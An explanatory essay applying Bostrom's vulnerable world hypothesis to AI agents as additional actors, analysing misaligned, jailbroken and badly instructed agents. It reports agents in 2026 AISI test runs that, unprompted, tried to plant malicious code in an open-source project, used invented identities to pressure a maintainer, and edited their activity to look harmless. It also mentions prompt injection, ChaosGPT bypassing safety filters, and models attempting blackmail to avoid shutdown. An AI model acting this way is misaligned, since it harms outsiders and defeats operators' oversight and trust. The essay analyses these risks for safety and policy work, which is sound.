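# AI agents as additional actors in a vulnerable world

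## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the argument about AI agents

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that continued invention will sooner or later produce a technology that devastates civilization by default, unless states first gain powers of policing and coordination that they lack today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and gave it its usual form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). He considers people, small groups and states as actors. A newer argument adds AI agents, which are software that works towards a goal largely unsupervised and that people now use to write code, answer mail and run business tasks. If companies and individuals run very many agents, and a few malfunction or come under the control of malicious people, the world may contain more actors capable of setting off a disaster than a count of people would suggest.

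### Easy nukes

Bostrom builds the hypothesis on a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", which starts from real history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Seventy-three years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons, and no terrorist groups or private individuals.

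Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, and that anyone could release the energy of the atom by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to explain why, and so spread the secret. If he had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, physicists shut out of their own field would have wondered what the government was so afraid of, and some would have worked it out. The authorities could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some, and shards of glass would have lain about for decades. In Bostrom's telling, nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what would happen then destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities, give up electricity and live under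 constant surveillance, and anyone who keeps forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

None of this happened, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial), many have been gray (harmful to some degree, or mixed), and none so far has been black, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

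That condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can watch its territory closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of. Murder, for example, continues despite every state's efforts to prevent it. The second is a limited capacity for global governance, since states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially where vital security interests are at stake. The third is diversity of motives, since the world contains a large number of actors with a wide and recognizably human range of aims. Many act largely from self-interest, and some, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would act in ways that destroy civilization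 even if it meant great personal sacrifice.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is more than a billion people today and, as a share of humanity, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression lowered world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was gone within a few years. The threshold is therefore high, though well short of extinction. Bostrom sets it there because he wants to know when the default condition becomes dangerous enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept a good deal more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional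 destruction of a whole region.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he writes that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because a protective technology can later remove a vulnerability, and civilization can leave the default condition. The main ways Bostrom sees to leave it are much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

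### The willing and the able

Easy nukes is the model case of what Bostrom calls a *Type-1 vulnerability*, a technology so destructive and easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilization. The argument about AI agents concerns this type. His other types cover technologies that tempt powerful states into mass destruction (Type-2a), technologies that tempt many people to do slight damage that adds up to devastation (Type-2b), and technologies with a hidden danger that well-meaning people set off by accident (Type-0).

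A Type-1 disaster requires someone who is both willing and able to cause it. Bostrom calls those who are able *empowered actors*, meaning people with the skill, materials and access to use a given destructive technology. A virologist who could make a pandemic strain is an empowered actor even if she has no wish to make one, while someone who wants to end the world but lacks the means is not.

In the easy nukes scenario, nearly everyone is able to cause mass destruction, so the overlap between those who are able and those who are willing is about as large as the apocalyptic residual itself. Bostrom thinks that for any act, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of humanity would choose it, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. With real nuclear weapons, hardly anyone is able, and the overlap has so far stayed empty or nearly so. The two groups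 can also change over time. Bostrom imagines a dangerous biological technique that at first only a few specialists in one kind of laboratory can use. Screening job applicants carefully would then lower the risk for some years, until the technique became easy enough for outsiders.

How large the overlap must be to threaten civilization depends on how much damage a single success does, as two of Bostrom's cases show. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorist organizations would become much more dangerous, but the great majority of cities might well survive, and Bostrom doubts that the case amounts to a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same amount of work by five such people produces a biological agent that kills billions from a single point of release. The task is no easier,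 and there is no reason to think that more people would attempt it, but Bostrom expects civilization to fall within a few years because only one group has to succeed. He also thinks that such groups exist. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

A Type-1 vulnerability therefore exists where it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm, or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. "Moderate" is relative here and includes the loss of a city. Additional actors matter differently in the two situations. Where a single release is enough, the danger depends on whether any actor is both willing and able to carry it out, and one capable newcomer could change that. If devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks, the number of attackers matters. Bostrom points out that the hundreds of bombers in the "easy nukes"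 scenario never have to coordinate, so scattered individuals can together do as much damage as an army.

### What AI agents are, and three ways they go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step, by using tools such as a web browser, an email account, a payment service or a computer's command line. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* similarly defines agentic systems as those that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". Agency in this sense is a matter of degree. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) measure it by how much of a system's behaviour is left unspecified, how far that behaviour is directed at a goal, how directly the system affects the world, and over how long a period it can achieve goals. A language model that can plan and book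 a holiday scores higher on these measures than an image classifier does.

AI agents are now ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, selected from 95 candidates, that were on the market at the end of 2025. To be included, an agent had to perform most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and handle new and loosely described tasks. The index also cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. Agents matter to the argument because they can do harm directly, for example by breaking into a website, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm through a person who acts on its output. Chan and colleagues add that an agent with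 no human in the loop may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anybody notices.

Every AI agent has a *developer*, the organization that trains the underlying model, and an *operator*, the person or organization that sets the agent to work and gives it tools and permissions. Three kinds of agent could cause harm that one or both of them would never have approved.

A *misaligned agent* pursues a goal, or uses means, that neither its developer nor its operator wanted. Suppose a traveller has an agent request a refund for a hotel booking, and the agent falsely tells the hotel that she was in hospital that week. She wanted the refund, but neither she nor the developer wanted the agent to make a false claim.

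A *jailbroken agent* serves a harmful goal because a user or an outsider has defeated or removed its safeguards. For example, an agent that sorts a small firm's email might open a message containing a fraudster's hidden instructions and send him the firm's bank details. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expects both states and criminals to try it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 study of systems in which many agents interact, treats agents as "vulnerable extensions of their principals" (the people or organizations they act for), since delegating work to an agent gives attackers a new way in. Sometimes the operator removes the safeguards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes ChaosGPT, an open-source project that bypassed the safety filters of the language model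 GPT-4 a month after the model's release and turned it into an agent with orders to "destroy humanity". It collected some material on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but made no progress toward its goal because it could neither plan far ahead nor hack computers.

A *badly instructed agent* causes harm while following careless, ambiguous or incomplete instructions. For example, a photographer tells an agent to free up disk space by deleting duplicates, forgets to mention that her edited pictures have almost the same names as the originals, and loses a month of work.

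The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. The photographer's case, for example, could be blamed on bad instructions or on an agent that should have asked first. Still, the kinds fit a common division in the field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between risks from malicious use and risks of malfunction, which include loss of control. The jailbroken agent mostly belongs under malicious use, and most of the misaligned cases would fall under malfunction.

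The three kinds have little to do with apocalyptic motives. Bostrom's residual consists of people who would accept their own ruin in order to ruin everyone else, whereas neither a badly instructed agent nor its operator has a destructive aim. Bostrom does leave some room for such cases. In a note, he suggests that Type-0 could count as the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation requires zero ill-intentioned actors. Agents that cause damage through error would sit somewhere between the two types, because a willing person could also misuse the technology, but in this instance nobody intended harm. Anyone who applies the hypothesis to agents has to replace the assumption that a dangerous actor is malicious with the rate at which agents, for whatever reason, attempt something harmful.

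### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. **AI agents can be actors of their own.** At least some agents begin and carry through courses of action that no person chose, so a count of the people involved leaves something out.
2. **Some fraction of agents attempt harmful acts.** Misalignment, jailbreaks and bad instructions all contribute to this fraction. It may be very small.
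3. **More actors raise the probability of catastrophe.** Where a Type-1 vulnerability exists, each further actor who might trigger it adds to the chance that somebody or something does.
4. **The attempts are independent enough for numbers to count.** A thousand agents add up to many actors only if they do not all behave alike in the same situation.
5. **Some agents could carry an attempt through despite defences.** They could obtain the skill, materials and access that the destructive technology requires, and could get past the people and systems that stand in the way.

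The conclusion is that in a world with a Type-1 vulnerability, wide deployment of AI agents makes devastation more likely than if people were the only actors. This is conditional, since the five premises do not include the claim that the urn holds a black ball. A reader who is sure it holds none can accept all five without worrying.

In Bostrom's terms, the second premise enlarges the group of willing actors, if "willing" also covers error, and the fifth makes some of the new members able to cause a catastrophe. The argument needs both premises. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million agents are at work and one in a hundred thousand attempts something gravely harmful in a given year. That makes a hundred attempts, but none of them causes a catastrophe if no agent can obtain a pathogen or anything comparable.

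The premise about numbers is the oldest. Bostrom himself remarks that if several actors each have some independent probability of taking an action alone, the probability that at least one takes it approaches one as their number grows. This depends heavily on independence, which is roughly plausible for people because they differ in upbringing, beliefs and mood. It is much less obvious for agents. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents rely on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the 30 products may amount to about three actors, or to some number between three and 30 that nobody has yet measured. How much this matters depends on the vulnerability. If one release is enough to cause devastation, three dangerous actors are plenty. If devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks, a shared flaw could mean that almost no agents attack, or that a great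 many do so at once.

The premise that agents are actors matters because, if they are only tools, every harmful act belongs to a person who used one badly. Agents would then add no one to the count of actors, although they might make existing people far more capable. Calling an agent an actor does not settle who is to blame. In an earlier paper, Chan and others (2023) insist that recognizing agency in an algorithmic system neither removes nor shifts human responsibility for the harm it does.

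### Where the parts come from

The argument joins claims that several groups of writers have made separately. Hendrycks and colleagues come nearest to it. Their chapter on malicious use begins by observing that when many actors have access to a dangerous technology, a single one is enough to cause devastation, and that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. They then distinguish tools such as hammers and toasters from agents, which act in the world to pursue open-ended goals, and warn that people could build agents with dangerous goals or let powerful agents loose. They list who might do this: people who want to cause harm, people who believe AI development should go as fast as possible, and people who have grown attached to a chatbot and think it deserves its freedom. In each case a human makes the decisive choice to release the agent. The five-premise argument also counts agents that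 nobody meant to let loose. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI systems that escape human control through flawed or drifting goals as a separate source of risk, under the heading of rogue AIs.

Chan and colleagues focus on ability, calling agents a potentially large "impact multiplier" for individuals or groups who wish to do harm. OpenAI's white paper uses the same expression more generally, as a heading in its discussion of the benefits of agents. Chan and colleagues reason that a person who must steer an AI system through a task is limited by their own expertise, whereas a capable agent could perform the whole task for them. This increases the number of people able to do harm without changing how many are willing to. The same paper also offers some support for the stronger claim. Agents may malfunction because of design flaws or attacks. They may also start other agents to handle parts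 of a task, and each of these can fail, be compromised by an attacker or work against the user's intentions. The number of agents at work can therefore grow without anyone having decided that it should.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI systems, accepts that operators may be careful at first but predicts that expected profits will lead them, over time, to give these systems more permissions and use them in more sensitive places. If that is right, agents would not need to break in to get the access that a catastrophe requires. They would become empowered actors through a long series of reasonable business decisions.

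The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is that it would confer great power and lower the barriers to making dangerous technologies. He treats the possibility that such a system escapes control as secondary. He thinks the focus on escape has even done some damage, because many people find the idea implausible and then dismiss the whole risk. His argument bears on the five premises because, even if agents never count as actors and never attempt anything a person did not order, they could still give the means of mass destruction to people who already want them. Bostrom's original argument would then apply without any additional actors.

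## When an AI agent counts as a separate actor

The first premise is that some AI agents are separate actors. Bostrom counts people because each person is a separate point from which a disaster could start, and an AI agent belongs in the same count if a disaster could start from it in the same way. Because the argument is about probability, the agent does not have to be conscious, have intentions or deserve blame.

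### A counterfactual criterion

A natural test is to compare a world with the agent to one without it. The agent counts as a separate actor only if a harmful attempt occurs that no human would have made without the agent.

To test whether a person "would have made" an attempt without an agent, we should replace the agent with an equally powerful tool that does exactly what the person directs and nothing else. Suppose a man has wanted for years to black out his city but cannot write code, and an agent now does the work for him. If he would still black out the city with the tool, the agent supplied only ability, and Bostrom's scheme already covers willing people who become able. If the attempt would not happen with the tool, the agent supplied the attempt itself. A cruder test would remove the agent and give the man nothing in its place, but this would count the agent as a new actor even when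 it supplied only ability.

An AI system can be powerful without counting as an actor on this test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system that designed non-toxic drug molecules so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. No person picked out the molecules, but the system only produced a list and did not attempt anything with it. Someone would have had to use the list to begin an attack.

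"Attempt" needs limits too, because a boiler that explodes also does harm that nobody wanted, but it is not an actor. An attempt here means a series of steps that something takes because they lead towards a result, and changes when they fail. The result may be harmless in itself, with the harm as a means or a side effect. Engineers can deal with boilers by fitting safety valves, because a boiler does not change its behaviour to get around a valve. An agent that meets an obstacle may go round it, as a person might, so defences against accidents may not stop it. Some agent failures are still closer to the boiler's, such as when an agent gets stuck in a loop and sends one customer the same email ten thousand times.

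### Applying it to the three kinds

A jailbroken agent mostly extends what a person already willing to do harm can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply the number with the necessary skills many times over. That forecast adds only people, and a jailbroken agent working for one of them would not count as another actor.

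The same holds when an outsider hijacks other people's agents. A fraudster who plants hidden instructions in a thousand inboxes may get a thousand agents to work for him, though none of their operators wanted this. The fraudster intended it, and he would have done the same thing with a thousand obedient tools.

The exception is an agent that carries on after the human stops. People lose their nerve, change their minds, fall ill or go to prison, and a plot among humans normally ends when the last plotter gives it up. An agent with its own access to money and computers might not notice that the human had stopped, or might treat the loss of contact as one more obstacle. After the point where the human would have stopped, no human is behind the attempt. This could matter a good deal for impulsive violence. Hendrycks and colleagues point to people who seemed stable and had no history of violence,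 then suddenly went on a shooting spree or planted a bomb. Such rage may fade long before anyone could finish a complicated attack. If a person could hand the whole task to an agent while still enraged, the attack could continue after the rage had faded.

Bad instructions add to the number of harmful attempts when the agent fills a gap in a way its operator never would have. Suppose a hospital technician tells an agent to check that the backup generators work, and the agent cuts the mains supply during an operation. With an ordinary switch, she would have waited until the theatres were empty, so the agent has added a harmful attempt that nobody would otherwise have made. But if she had typed the wrong date into the instructions, and would have typed the same date into a simple timer, the agent would only have repeated her mistake.

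A misaligned agent is the clearest case of a separate actor. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a British government test in July 2026 in which one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project although nobody had directed it to. But whether a misaligned agent counts as an additional actor also depends on what its operator would have been willing to do. If a company's agent breaks privacy law to raise sales, and the company's managers would willingly have done the same, the agent has saved them effort but is not an additional actor.

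### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT, a 2023 project that turned GPT-4 into an agent with orders to destroy humanity, is harder to classify. Its other goals included "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". A person wrote these instructions, so on a plain reading there was one willing person with a jailbroken agent, and the agent was not an additional actor. Hendrycks and colleagues read it roughly this way, as an example of how malicious actors could deliberately create rogue AIs.

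But writing three orders takes a minute, and people write such things as a joke, as a stunt or to see what happens. If that happened here, no human would have done the work by hand, compiling research on nuclear weapons and posting messages to win the public over. The agent took the orders literally and made an attempt, although a feeble one, so on this reading it did add an actor. The logs can't show whether this reading is right, because they would look the same if the person had meant the orders seriously.

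It helps a little to compare an agent with an equally powerful tool that makes the user order every search and message. A user who is joking would get bored after a few steps, while a serious one would keep going. Agents remove this tedium, which has until now stopped a good many people from acting on their worst ideas. In Bostrom's "moderately easy" cases, an attack takes five people a year, and few idle wishes survive a year of work. If an agent could do that work in response to one sentence, idle wishes would begin to matter. The resulting attempts could be attributed to new actors, or to a larger group of willing humans, since being willing now takes so little effort. The choice doesn't affect the probability of a catastrophe as long as no attempt is counted twice.

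ChaosGPT's order to attain immortality raises the problem of persistence again. An agent that could make itself hard to delete would continue after its author had forgotten about it, and from then on the attempt would be the agent's alone. ChaosGPT was far from capable of this. Hendrycks and colleagues include survival and spreading among the abilities it lacked, so on either reading it was never an empowered actor.

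If someone releases a stronger agent because he thinks it deserves freedom, and it then causes mass destruction, he chose the release but not the attack. An agent that only did what he told it to would not have attacked, so this one counts as an additional actor, though he still bears some responsibility for releasing it.

### The objection that agents are only tools

A sceptic can reply that this takes the word "agent" too literally. Software has only the goals that people give it. A developer trained the model, an operator wrote the instructions, and a patient investigator could trace every harmful act back through a chain of human choices. On this view, an agent that does something terrible is a badly designed or carelessly used tool, and only the designers and users count as actors.

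Legal scholars have often preferred not to treat machines as separate actors. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems cause injuries. Balkin agreed with Ryan Calo that little is gained "by pretending contemporary robots exhibit anything like intent".

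Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems "are already their own distinct actors", for two reasons. First, AI systems make decisions that no human conceived of, reviewed or ratified. They have made countless such decisions while planning and hosting live events, completing software projects that take experts hours, and beating video games that call for strategy. People delegate tasks so that they don't have to make these decisions themselves. Second, no human fully controls or observes what shapes an AI system's goals. The system pursues a task as it understands it and develops subgoals as it works. Its goals emerge from a mixture of its original training, later rounds of reinforcement learning, the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it has stored from earlier work. Arbel and colleagues add that nobody has solved alignment, so people should always expect some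 gap between what they want and what AI systems do.

AI agents do make decisions that no human reviews, but that alone doesn't make them separate actors. A satellite navigation system also chooses turns without review, and it isn't considered a dangerous actor. Unreviewed decisions matter when the agent can do things its user would have refused, and when something other than the user's wishes can make it do them. The second condition depends on the point about goals. As evidence, Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. They write that this happens "under the right conditions", so the experiments show that something other than the user's wishes can drive an agent's choices, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

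Tracing an AI agent's behaviour back to choices made by its developer and operator doesn't show that either of them chose the harmful act. A bank clerk who steals may have been shaped by her parents, her school and the bank's bonus scheme, but she counts as a separate actor because none of the people behind those influences chose the theft. Balkin's question about law is a separate one. Someone can agree with him that only humans should bear legal duties and still think that a world with millions of agents has more places where a disaster could start.

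The sceptic's view of agents as tools fits much of their present use. When an agent drafts a letter and a person reads it before it is sent, a tool that only followed instructions would have produced much the same result. The view becomes less convincing as agents run for longer and people check their work less. The reply by Arbel and colleagues is therefore best read as a claim about some agents, which is all the first premise requires.

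### How many actors are there?

If some agents are actors, someone has to count them. Arbel and colleagues show why this is hard with a story set in 2030. An assistant called Claude 6.1-Agent offers to improve a householder's slow internet connection. The householder taps "Yes", and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service that runs on another company's model, GPT-7. A cluster of cheap open-source agents, built on the model Qwen-3-Mini, examines the router and looks for nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with the rest. After twenty minutes it announces that a 60 per cent improvement is possible and offers the technical details, which the householder declines.

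Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using the neighbours' connections, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. One or more of the AI systems found a known weakness in how routers pair with devices, entered default passwords, and used whichever connections opened. This is unauthorized access, a federal crime, even though nobody broke in by force. When the householder asks the assistant to investigate, it reports that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AI programs, and that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the configuration that led to the access. MeshBoost claims that its programs only pass on what users supply, and the other assistants say they stayed within the householder's settings. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody acknowledges build 3847.20b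 as theirs.

If the agent had been an obedient instrument, the householder would have moved the router to a better shelf or, at most, bought a new one. No human would have attempted the intrusion, so by the counterfactual criterion the story contains at least one additional actor. Whether it contains more than one depends on what counts as one actor.

Counting by *running instance* treats each separately running copy as one actor. The first Claude and its seventeen copies make eighteen actors, not counting the GPT-7 modules, the Qwens, Alexa and the MeshBoost programs. Anyone with complete logs could count them all, but the total means little. If the assistant had split the job among four copies, the total would be much lower, but the contractor would be no safer.

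Counting by *model* gives the story three named actors, plus whatever Alexa and MeshBoost run on. This count is much steadier, and it reflects that copies of one model share the same training. It also groups the assistant in this house with every other copy of Claude 6.1 in the world, including copies that work for the contractor.

Counting by *operator* gives about three actors: the householder, the firm behind the analysis service, and MeshBoost. A court would find this count useful because operators can be located and made to pay damages. But using it to assess the first premise assumes the answer, because this count can never exceed the number of people and organizations, however many agents they run.

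Counting by *shared goal* might give one actor, since everything in the story seems to work toward a faster connection. It might give two if the MeshBoost programs or the mysterious build had a different goal. Arbel and colleagues stress that a cluster of AI systems may have identical goals, competing goals, or a mixture of both. The householder cannot tell from outside which of these is the case.

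### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. *Thin* identity ties each action of an AI system to a human principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. They compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities, so that investigators can trace a suspicious payment to a person. In the home-network story, thin identity would reveal who had set build 3847.20b to work.

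*Thick* identity sorts the mass of copies, models and services into distinct agents that last over time and have stable, coherent goals of their own. Arbel and colleagues want this because they think that holding humans liable will not always be enough. Where a principal cannot fully control an agent, the law would have to influence the agent directly, through penalties that set back its goals, and a penalty on the wrong agent deters nobody. Humans are easy to tell apart because each has one body, but a single conversation with a language model can move between computer chips in several countries, and agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose giving companies run by AI systems their own legal standing.

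Thin identity is compatible with either answer to the first premise, because an investigator can establish that an agent belonged to a firm whether or not anyone there would have done what the agent did. The probability argument does not need thick identity, although thick identity is close to the count by shared goal and may look like the natural meaning of "separate actor". Deterrence requires something that persists long enough to suffer a penalty, but an agent that has no stable goals and runs for twenty minutes can cause a catastrophe. The Qwens would have been just as dangerous if they had been working with something worse than a router.

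### The count that the argument needs

The argument depends on how many separate occasions an agent has to begin a harmful attempt, and on what share of those occasions it begins one. Suppose that a million households each give the assistant one job, that it uses eighteen copies for every job, and that one job in 100,000 ends in an intrusion, for a total of about ten intrusions. Applying the same rate to the eighteen million copies would predict 180, eighteen times too many, because the copies in each household cooperate on one attempt. Counting models would give a single actor, with no way to show that it had a million opportunities.

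Bostrom treats human groups the same way. When five people spend a year on one biological weapon, he is interested in whether the group succeeds, and it would be strange to count their work as five attempts. "Actor" is then shorthand for a source of attempts. One copy working alone, or a group of copies working together, counts as one actor for as long as the job lasts.

Ten intrusions in a million jobs is only an average. How far the real number strays from it depends on the fourth premise, independence.

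### Whether agents belong to the apocalyptic residual

Agents fit poorly into Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members act from human motives and accept great cost to themselves.

Few people would try to cause general destruction, in large part because most who are angry enough to want it also want to go on living. A program that shuts down when its job is finished has no obvious stake in surviving. Arbel and colleagues think penalties could still deter AI agents, because an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to pursue any goal. On their account, a competent agent will refrain from a harmful act if the penalty would on balance set its goal back. The same reasoning suggests that an agent with long-term plans should want civilization to survive, since it needs someone to keep the power stations running. This offers some reassurance about patient, far-sighted agents,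 but it does not cover an agent that exists only for a short job, one whose goal the harmful act would itself fulfil, or one that fails to foresee what the act will do.

The range of motives also fits AI agents poorly, because an agent may cause devastation without any destructive aim. In the world of easy nukes, a battery company might tell an agent to finish a series of materials tests by Friday. When the supplier refuses to deliver a certain metal, the agent orders it from a less careful supplier, places it between two sheets of glass as the test plan requires, and switches on the current. Nobody at the company would have done this, and the agent does so only to keep to the schedule. The explosion destroys the city, as an attack by Aum Shinrikyo would have, but the agent shares none of that group's motives.

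It seems best to leave the residual as Bostrom defined it and treat agents as a second group with its own rate. That rate will be hard to estimate, because the record for agents covers only a few years and each new model may behave differently from the last. Humans have long records of crime, terrorism and war, but even for them, figures about character alone are a weak guide. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 per cent of the population, but almost none of these people ever attempt mass murder.

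### Control incidents

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced AI. The practices make a distinction close to the counterfactual criterion. The document uses the abbreviation SI, for "super intelligence", instead of AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to a recent executive order that told agencies to change the term in their official communications.

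According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take a significant uninstructed action that compromises the explicit or implicit rules or safeguards the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives the same definition. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish these incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system, because the AI system is the source of the harm and hacking need not be involved. Their examples include unauthorized payments, unauthorized messages to outsiders and the misuse of machinery. They also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident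 but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

This definition sorts the three kinds of agent much as the criterion does. It includes misaligned agents but excludes agents that act on prompt injection and agents whose model somebody has secretly trained to misbehave on a signal, because the agencies count such actions as instructed. A hijacked agent's act is still *unsanctioned*, meaning that its operator neither ordered nor permitted it, but a count of people already includes the human adversary behind it. Badly instructed agents are again divided. An agent that does exactly what a foolish order demands is excluded because it acted on instruction, while one that oversteps a limit too obvious to mention is included because it broke an implicit rule. Since the definition covers one or more agents, a swarm that breaks out together counts as one incident, which is the right unit for the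 probability argument.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the definition's exclusion of hijacked and backdoored agents a blind spot, because incidents involving them also have victims. He sells protection against such incidents, but he has a point, since a company that loses its data suffers the same loss whoever gave the order. The exclusion is still correct for a count of additional actors, with one gap. If a hijacked agent continues after the hijacker has lost interest, its first act was instructed but its later ones arguably were not, and the definition gives no clear rule for when that change occurs.

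Investigators also have to determine what kind of event occurred. The article in Eurasia Review warns against confusing a malicious person directing an AI tool, an agent exceeding its task without direction, and a model giving a wrong answer. The first two can cause similar visible damage. An agent's fluent account of its own conduct cannot replace tool logs, network records and testimony from the people affected. In the home-network story, the householder has little more than such accounts to go on.

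The agencies' categories may still change. Slides from a May 2026 NIST workshop describe plans for one line of work on attacks against AI systems and another on "AI Misuse and Malfunction", which would have put jailbroken and misaligned agents in one category. The October practices separate them, but apply mainly to agents in training and testing. CISA, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, mainly has in mind unreleased systems "with reduced safeguards". Companies that deploy agents may also follow the practices but are not required to, so the resulting reports will probably cover agents in laboratories much better than the far more numerous agents already used in offices and homes.

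## What agents have done without being told to

The second premise is that some fraction of AI agents attempt harmful acts. In the second half of 2026, a British government institute and several AI companies disclosed that agents under test had attacked real organizations, or tried to deceive real people, who had no part in the tests. Such attempts do happen, but their frequency is harder to estimate because it depends on what job the agents had, which safeguards the testers had switched off, and how many other agents did the same job without causing trouble.

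### The AI Security Institute's test runs

The clearest numbers come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes how staff compared two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. They tested seven models in 122 runs in total. The agents had open access to the internet, as a human attacker would. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking in the public versions of these models.

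On 28 July 2026 the Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped every run within about an hour. The team then checked the records and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, starting on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The five other models had 44 runs between them and took no such actions.

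In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented online identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials to reuse. Later agents found and used these, so the ten runs were not independent attempts. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one long sequence.

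AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI adds that several cases came close to causing harm, that avoiding it depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The agents did all this to solve the challenge. In several runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules, and the Institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. This is only part of the explanation, since an agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.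 Incomplete instructions therefore explain part of the case, although most people would think this limit too obvious to spell out. Nobody at the Institute would have impersonated several people to pass a hacking exercise, so by the counterfactual criterion the agent was an additional actor. It is unclear when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and how far it believed the situation was a fictional test.

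A second testing firm reported similar cases on the same day. According to the Axios article *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models in the two sets of cases sometimes succeeded in compromising outside systems.

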